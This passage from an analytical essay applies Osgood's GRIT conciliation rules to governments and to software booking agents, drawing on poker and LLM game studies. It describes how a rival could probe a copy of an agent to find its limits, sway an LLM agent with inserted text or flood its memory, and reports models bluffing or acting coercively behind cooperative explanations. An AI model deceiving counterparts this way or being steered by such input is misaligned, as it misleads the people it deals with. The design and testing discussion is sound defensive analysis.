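A smaller budget protects the initiator from open exploiters, but it also makes the initiator give up on more of the fearful counterparts. The table below shows the share of fearful counterparts the initiator would reassure if they answered each 2-unit step with a probability of 40 per cent, and the share if they were slower and answered with a probability of only 20 per cent.

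| Loss budget, all of which an open exploiter takes | Steps | Prompt fearful counterparts reassured | Slow fearful counterparts reassured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 6 units | 3 | 78% | 49% |
| 10 units | 5 | 92% | 67% |
| 20 units | 10 | 99% | 89% |

Imagine a hundred such rivalries, thirty with open exploiters and seventy with fearful counterparts. Raising the budget from 10 to 20 units gives the exploiters another 300 units in total. If the fearful governments respond promptly, the initiator wins over about five more of them, giving exploiters 60 units for each one. If they respond slowly, the initiator wins over about fifteen more, giving exploiters roughly 20 units for each. Including the extra steps that fearful governments ignore would raise both per-government figures somewhat. The best budget therefore depends on how quickly a fearful government can respond,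 which the initiator may be able to learn from the counterpart's behaviour in earlier disputes.

Poker programs face the same difficulty. Li and Huang tested a cautious rule that waited for firm evidence of a weakness before trying to exploit it. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, the rule never acted against any of twelve opponents whose play was slightly wrong in many places, yet it kept spending chips on probes. A bolder rule that acted at once on incomplete evidence lost 0.66 chips a hand against one of them. A strategy halfway between safe play and full exploitation did much better, capturing 46 per cent of the available gain with 6 per cent of the exposure against one strong example of this type of opponent. If conciliation works similarly, an initiator may get much of the benefit of cooperation well before taking its largest steps, but nobody has shown this for governments.

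Theory also suggests that an initiator cannot avoid this loss altogether. Müller and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Lattimore about players who see only the outcome of the action they took. Such a player cannot both keep its loss relative to one fixed action within a constant and be sure of doing nearly as well, over time, as the best alternative. An initiator is in a similar position because it never sees how the counterpart would have responded to a step it did not take. Its fixed action is to continue the arms race. The parallel is loose because the theorem compares actions against a given series of outcomes, whereas GRIT tries to change what the counterpart does.

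A cap on step size has a different drawback, since it restricts cooperation with counterparts that have already proved willing. Suppose three in ten of the counterparts that reciprocated an 8-unit step are imitators, and the initiator is deciding whether to move to 16. With the payoffs above, the larger step earns an extra 16 points from each honest counterpart and loses an extra 8 to each imitator. The average gain is 8.8 points in that round alone, so the initiator should take the larger step if it is judged on averages.

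The case for a cap therefore depends on the floor, because a loss that ends deterrence does harm far out of proportion to its size in units. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) distinguishes protection against deceptive opponents from the ability to profit despite an inaccurate model, and finds that most earlier methods achieve only one of them. An initiator can likewise be wrong about both the counterpart's motives and its own floor. If the true floor were 70 units instead of 60, an initiator with 100 units would stay above it after losing a 16-unit step but not after losing a 32-unit one. The same is true if the floor is 60 per cent of the counterpart's strength and the counterpart gains what the initiator loses, since losing 32 units would leave the initiator with 68 when it needed about 79. A cap of 16 would require a total budget of at least 16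 units, but the initiator could reserve everything above the first 10 for counterparts that had already reciprocated.

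## What changes when the agent is automated

A company could build the procedure in the previous section into the software that deals with its rivals. The software would never abandon the procedure out of impatience, and it could check its loss budget before every step. But a rival can study a program more closely than one government can study another, and Osgood's rules need some adaptation before a program can apply them.

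### Two booking agents

Two delivery companies might plan their routes on the same rented cluster of 1,000 machines, each using a software agent to book them. Any machine that one agent leaves free may go to the other, so each agent books 500 although its company usually needs about 350, and both companies pay for idle machines. The first company's rival may be overbooking because it is afraid of running short, or because it hopes that the first company will run short before Christmas, miss its deliveries and lose customers.

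The first company decides to try GRIT. If the rival takes advantage, the company can withhold access to its live traffic data and the fees it pays the rival to deliver parcels in remote areas. The table includes the firm answer, the cap and the loss budget that earlier sections added to Osgood's rules.

| Rule | What the booking agent or its company does |
|---|---|
| Keep retaliatory capacity (1 and 2) | Keeps the right to cut off the traffic data at once and to withdraw the parcel business at a month's notice |
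| Graduate the risk (3) | Releases 10 machines for two weeks, and more after reciprocation, up to a cap of 40 |
| Vary the sphere (4) | Alternates between machines, storage and the most popular booking times |
| Show sincere intent (5) | Stops the company's other software from making hostile moves in the meantime |
| Announce and invite (6 and 7) | Posts a dated notice in a log both companies can read, and invites any easing in return |
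| Carry out on schedule (8) | Releases the machines at the stated hour |
| Persist (9) | Continues until unreciprocated steps have used up a budget of 100 machine-weeks, which is five steps |
| Make steps verifiable (10) | Asks the cluster's owner to publish all bookings |
| Answer encroachment | Recalls released machines if the rival uses more than it has booked, and refers harsher answers to a manager |

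A company that runs many agents can easily overlook Rule 5. If its pricing software offers the rival's best customers lower prices in the same week that its booking agent releases machines, the rival will probably dismiss the release as a trick.

The company can also lose retaliatory capacity without giving up any machines. If it signed a five-year parcel contract as a goodwill gesture, it could no longer threaten to withdraw that business. If the rival found another source of traffic data, cutting off the company's feed would no longer hurt the rival, even though the company had conceded nothing. The company therefore has to check regularly how effective its threats still are.

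### Who authorises a firm answer

The agent can recall machines on its own authority because a mistaken recall does little harm. Penalties need more care, since software that makes many checks also raises many false alarms. Suppose the agent checks 1,000 of the rival's jobs each week. Five use unbooked machines, and the agent catches all five but also flags 1 per cent of the innocent jobs. Only about a third of its fifteen alarms are genuine. In the earlier calculation, an initiator had to be about 17 per cent sure of an encroachment before taking back its loss and 80 per cent sure before punishing. By those thresholds, the agent could recall machines after every alarm, but a person should examine the evidence before the agent cuts off the traffic data.

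Language models do misread situations in this way. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had fifteen of them play a war game in which each side saw only part of the map. The game rejected 5.6 per cent of their 5,258 actions as illegal. More than half of the rejected actions came from mistaken beliefs about the board, such as orders to units the model did not have. A booking agent with similar lapses could punish an encroachment that never happened.

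But waiting for approval weakens deterrence. The rival can encroach on a Friday evening if it knows that nobody will approve a response before Monday. Software that responded whenever it identified the culprit would avoid this delay. In an earlier example, responding every time the culprit was known was enough to make a penalty equal to the gain an effective deterrent.

The company could keep much of this advantage by having the agent announce a penalty and impose it a day later unless a manager cancels it. Withdrawing the parcel business is harder to undo, so that decision should still need a director's consent.

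### What software strengthens and weakens

The table lists five ways software differs from a government or a human negotiator. Most of the claims about how these differences affect GRIT are based on argument rather than experiment.

| Feature of software | What it strengthens | What it weakens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival can test a copy or probe repeatedly | Nothing | Any threshold the rival can stay below | Argued |
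| A fixed rule runs exactly as written | The credibility of promises and warnings | Limits that depend on the rival not knowing them | Argued for ordinary programs; experiments show that some language models are inconsistent |
| Exchanges can outrun human review | The speed of a firm answer | Human control of losses and escalation | Argued |
| Nobody can take back disclosed data | Nothing | Reversible steps and the restoration of losses | Argued |
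| Memory may reset between encounters | The chance of a fresh start after a mistake | The loss budget and the record of past conduct | Argued |

### Learning the threshold

Suppose the booking agent ignores unbooked use below 10 machine-hours a day, because discrepancies that small are usually clock errors. If a rival has an exact copy of the agent, and the copy always responds the same way, ten tests can locate any limit between 0 and 1,000 machine-hours, because each test halves the remaining range. The rival can then take 9 machine-hours a day, or 3,285 a year, without provoking a response. Searching for the limit on the live agent would have provoked at least one.

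The rival may not need to steal the copy if the company uses a publicly available language model, because it can download the same model and guess at its instructions. Some randomness in the model's responses makes each test less informative, and Ricci notes that rerunning a match from the same starting map does not reproduce the same actions. But the rival can easily run many tests on a copy. If the agent answers a certain encroachment half the time, 400 trials will usually put the rival's estimate of that rate within five percentage points.

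A running total offers some protection. With an additional limit of 20 machine-hours a week, a rival taking 9 a day would trigger a response on the third day. Because the total resets each week, though, a rival that knew the limit could stay just below it and take about 1,000 machine-hours a year indefinitely.

The company could instead answer small encroachments at random. If the rival loses 100 machine-hours in all when it is caught, it loses on average by encroaching for *x* hours when the chance of an answer is above *x*/100. For 9 hours, the agent needs to answer a little over 9 per cent of the time. Even if the rival learns these probabilities from a copy of the agent, it gains nothing on average by encroaching, unless the copy also reveals the random numbers the live agent will use. However, the penalty is more than ten times the size of the offence, which could start the escalation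 described earlier. The rival is more likely to accept the penalty if both companies have agreed to it in their contracts with the cluster's owner.

A rival can also divide its encroachments among many short encounters. If the agent gives every new account its own loss budget of 100 machine-weeks, a rival that opens 40 accounts can take 4,000. The company can prevent this by tying each budget to the business that pays the bill. If it can't identify that business, it can set one shared budget for all newcomers, though a single exploiter could then use it up and leave none for honest newcomers.

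Some safeguards therefore survive a rival's tests better than others. A threshold works only while the rival does not know it, but a total loss budget still works after the rival learns the exact figure, because it limits how much the rival can take through the initiator's concessions.

### Agents that learn

The company might prefer an agent that adapts to its rival's behaviour. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) describes how to instruct a language model to reciprocate. The agent takes a moving average of signs of cooperation over a set number of periods and adjusts its behaviour within fixed bounds.

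A moving average can allow steady exploitation. If the agent stays generous as long as the rival cooperated in at least eight of the last ten periods, the rival can exploit it twice in every ten periods indefinitely. Over 500 periods, that is 100 exploitations, all of which a loss budget would count.

*ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns during a conversation which of several written strategies to use. Before each turn it picks a strategy at random, favouring those with higher scores. The scores shrink by a tenth each turn so the agent can adapt to a changing partner. A score earned seven turns ago counts for less than half its original value, and one earned 22 turns ago for less than a tenth.

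An opponent that knew about this fading could take something, behave well until firm strategies had lost their advantage, and then take something again. The agent might partly resist this, because it also trains a small predictor on earlier turns, and that predictor could retain some of the lesson. Li and colleagues did not test such an opponent, so the danger is a plausible inference from the design.

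Replacing random choice with a method that usually picked the best-looking strategy lowered the overall score from 3.91 to 3.61. This is modest support for unpredictability, because the test covered 14 scenarios with one conversation each, and the partner adapted to the agent without trying to discover its rule for choosing strategies.

### Rules that models may not follow

An ordinary program can release machines at noon on Monday regardless of what has happened since the announcement. A rival that can inspect the program has more reason to believe the announcement than it would have to believe a politician's promise. But the promise still depends on the company's willingness to leave the program alone, since a manager could replace it on Sunday night.

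Language models may be much less steady. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) measured how often four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, changed their action from one round to the next. The models played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, in six settings such as business and international relations. They played 19,200 pairings of ten rounds each, and in half of these pairings both players sent a short, non-binding message before each move.

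Without messages, the models changed their action 63.8 per cent of the time. Qwen and Granite did so more than 90 per cent of the time, mostly by alternating between the two actions. Alternating is worse than choosing at random for an initiator that needs a reputation for keeping its word, and it is easy to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that always defects against an alternating player averages 3 points a round, as much as it would get from mutual cooperation, while the alternating player averages half a point.

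Messages reduced the switching to 18.9 per cent and made cooperation more common. This supports Osgood's insistence on announcements, although switching fell significantly in only 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and rose significantly in five, all with social or team settings.

Lorè and colleagues then replayed recorded games with different messages to see what had made the models more consistent. Compared with no message, a partner's message reduced Qwen's expected switching by about 13 percentage points, irrelevant text by 7, and Qwen's own message by about 5. When the replay presented irrelevant text as the partner's message, all four models became less consistent. A rival might therefore be able to make an agent less consistent by sending it irrelevant text, although nobody in the experiment was trying to do so.

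A partner's last move also affected how the models responded to its messages. When the partner had just chosen the action that counts as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, one model, Gemma, was about 12 points more likely to switch after a selfish message than after a friendly one. When the partner had chosen the other action, Gemma was about 24 points less likely to switch after the selfish message. Osgood's view that deeds clarify words seems to apply to these models.

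These results show how small models behave without an assigned strategy. An agent with explicit instructions may do better. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a survey of agent software, reports that language models interpreted assigned strategies, such as punishing defectors, and chose suitable actions with high accuracy. The experiment by Lorè and colleagues also had no programmed defector, so while it shows that messages made play steadier, it does not show that they protected anyone from exploitation.

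Larger models can respond strongly to how someone describes the situation. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated the dispute over American attempts to acquire Greenland. Eight leading models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, four of which counted as escalation.

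| Description of the situation | Escalatory actions in the English games |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.7% |
| Emphasis on possible American coercion | 28.6% |
| Emphasis on international law and self-determination | 10.9% |

All eight models escalated more when the description emphasised coercion, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4.7 changed least and Kimi K2.6 most. The figures call for some caution because Adl and Williams classified 317 of the 2,572 games in the English sample as the output of a mock program.

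The booking agent could therefore apply the same rule about firm answers mildly after one briefing and harshly after another. A rival that can put text in front of the agent has some influence over how harshly it acts. The company could reduce that influence by having ordinary code decide when to recall machines and how large a penalty to propose, and using the language model only to write the messages.

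Firmness may also vary by model. Adl and Williams cite work from 2024 in which Claude paid to punish other players in repeated games but GPT-4o did not. A company that switched models might therefore change how its agent responds to encroachment without changing the agent's instructions.

Adl and Williams also found cases in which a model acted coercively while giving an explanation that sounded cooperative or legally respectable. They found these by reading selected games, so the cases do not show how common the pattern is. The cases are still a reason to classify a rival's response by what it does with the machines and to ignore how it describes its intentions.

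### Faster than human review

Two booking agents could complete a round of GRIT every minute. If a manager reads the log each morning, 1,440 rounds pass between reviews. In the earlier example, a rival that took small amounts while reciprocating every step needed about 57 rounds to bring the initiator to its floor. At one round per minute, that would take less than an hour.

Mistakes would spread just as quickly. In an earlier calculation, ten slightly exaggerated responses multiplied the original act about sixfold. Governments might take months to exchange ten responses and could talk in the meantime, while agents responding once a minute would take ten minutes.

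Fast exchanges also undermine Osgood's case for persistence. The initiator learns almost nothing about a rival from five unanswered steps in five minutes if the rival's managers have not yet seen the first one. The agent would exhaust its budget and conclude that the rival was expansionist before anyone there had made a decision. The company should therefore base the interval between steps on how long the rival's managers need to respond, even if the agent could act sooner.

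Speed is an advantage when the agent gives firm answers. In the earlier example, deterrence required a 50 per cent chance of an answer if it came in the same round, but an 85 per cent chance if it came five rounds late. The agent can combine quick answers with slow concessions by recalling machines immediately but releasing new ones only every two weeks. It should also stop all further concessions when losses reach a daily limit, and wait for a person to restart it.

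### Data and memory

The company can recall machines but not information. If it shares traffic data for route planning and the rival's sales team uses the data to find the company's customers, cutting off access prevents further disclosures but doesn't undo the first.

This makes misuse harder to deter than the theft of machine time. Let *g* be the rival's gain and suppose the company detects and responds to misuse 75 per cent of the time. If it could take back the gain, it would need an additional penalty of more than 0.33*g*. It cannot take back the gain from misused data, so the penalty has to exceed 1.33*g*, four times as much. Even if it detected every case, the penalty would have to exceed *g*. By the earlier analysis, a series of mutual penalties dies out only if each is smaller than the act it responds to. The company therefore cannot deter misuse of its data and also be sure of avoiding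 escalation, unless the rival accepts the penalty as deserved.

Small disclosures may also add up to a large one. Suppose the company charges a fixed fee plus amounts proportional to a parcel's weight, distance and urgency, and offers to share one price quotation a week as a conciliatory step. After four suitably different quotations, the rival can work out the whole formula and predict every price the company will charge. The fourth quotation therefore does far more damage than the first, although both are the same size by Osgood's standard.

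Information that soon loses its value is safer to share. A traffic report is of little use after a day, so a rival that misuses one loses access to many more. The company should count information that keeps its value against its loss budget at full value as soon as it shares it, whatever the rival promises.

Software can lose the record of what it has conceded and what the other side has done. In Ricci's game, models carried no memory between matches. Within a match, the program called each model afresh every turn and supplied the visible board, the results of the previous turn and up to 40 recent diplomatic entries.

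If a booking agent worked this way for months, a rival could break a promise and then send 40 trivial messages to push the promise out of the record. A complete reset would do more harm. A tit-for-tat player that forgets a constant defector between encounters loses a point each time by cooperating first. Over 100 encounters, it loses 100 points compared with mutual defection, and the rival gains 400.

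The remedy for forgetting is to keep the loss budget and the record of promises in an external ledger that the agent reads before each step but cannot erase. Forgetting has one benefit, because an agent that remembers nothing can't carry its suspicion of one rival into its dealings with another, as Keiffer and Deutsch's human subjects seemed to do. The company can keep this benefit by giving each rival a separate account in the ledger.

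### What models do with conciliatory offers

Ricci's game gives some idea of how current language models respond to offers of peace. Each side tried to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. The models could exchange messages, propose a three-turn ceasefire or a permanent peace, and issue ultimatums. Over 54 matches they sent 1,804 free messages, but few of their formal proposals succeeded.

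| Proposal | Made | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire | 46 | 3 |
| Peace | 14 | 1 |
| Ultimatum | 59 | 3 |

The models' refusals may have been reasonable. Winning earned 3 points and peace earned each side 1, so a model that put its chance of winning above one in three could expect more points from fighting on. A ceasefire stopped tank attacks but not nuclear launches, and it gave the other side time to finish its bomb. Accepting an ultimatum earned half a point, compared with none for losing, so it made sense only for a model that expected to lose.

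The only accepted peace offer came with a threat. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 units of uranium required for a bomb, though it had 24, and offered peace as the alternative to defeat. GLM 5.2, which had 11 units, accepted. This was deterrence with some bluff, so it does not support Osgood's case for unilateral concessions. The sample was also small and unbalanced, and the game was close to winner-takes-all. A booking agent and its rival have more reason to accept an offer, because both can gain from fewer idle machines.

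Li and colleagues come closer to testing GRIT itself. Their twelve strategies included an instruction to announce and carry out a small unilateral step when talks deadlocked, invite reciprocation without demanding it, and increase cooperation if the response was positive. The agents used these strategies in Sotopia, a collection of simulated social situations, and another language model scored the results.

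| Strategy | Average final reward |
|---|---|
| No strategy | 3.79 |
| GRIT | 3.90 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.92 |
| The two highest-scoring strategies | 4.00 |

In one situation, a homeowner wanted a cousin's partner to move out. Without strategies, the two repeated their positions until time ran out, but with strategies they reached an agreement. Li and colleagues credit a GRIT instruction at the eighth turn with drawing out a small concession.

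The averages are weak evidence for or against GRIT. The program chose strategies to suit each situation, so GRIT and tit-for-tat were used in different conversations. It could also change strategy every turn, whereas Osgood's initiator carries out a planned series. The instruction mentioned preserving the ability to retreat if exploited, but it did not require the agent to persist or to answer encroachment. No partner was programmed to exploit the agent.

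The same list shows how easily someone could program a false conciliator. Another of the twelve strategies is to make a small early concession that creates a sense of obligation, with the note that this "often yields larger returns". A rival using that strategy would begin much like a sincere initiator. The booking agent could protect itself by crediting a concession only for what it adds to the company's own security, as suggested in the previous section.

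### An experiment that would test the rules

No published study appears to have tested Osgood's full set of rules on AI agents. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) observes that few controlled experiments with language models vary basic conditions studied in international relations, such as communication or how long the players expect to interact. Both conditions are central to GRIT.

A suitable experiment could use the two booking agents. The initiator would have five safeguards that researchers could switch on or off separately: announcements, carrying out steps whatever the response, small steps above a fixed floor, firm answers, and a total loss budget. Each of the 32 combinations would face five programmed rivals: a fearful one, an open exploiter, one that encroaches in small amounts, one that waits for a large step, and one that first practises on a copy of the initiator.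 At 100 games per pairing, testing one version of the initiator would take 16,000 games.

Each game should last 400 rounds, without the players knowing when it will end. Researchers would record the initiator's total loss after 50, 100, 200 and 400 rounds. If the loss levels off, the safeguards limit how much the rival can take in total, but if it roughly doubles whenever the number of rounds doubles, they only slow the rival down. Researchers would also need to count how many fearful rivals the initiator wins over and how often it punishes an accident, because an agent that never concedes anything would otherwise look like the safest design.

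The researchers should erase the initiator's memory at intervals in some games and vary the description of the rival in others, since Adl and Williams found that descriptions matter so much. They should also run every combination twice, once with a language model given written instructions and once with an ordinary program that applies the same rules exactly, for a total of 32,000 games. If both lose heavily, the rules need changing, but if only the language model does, the problem is its failure to follow them.
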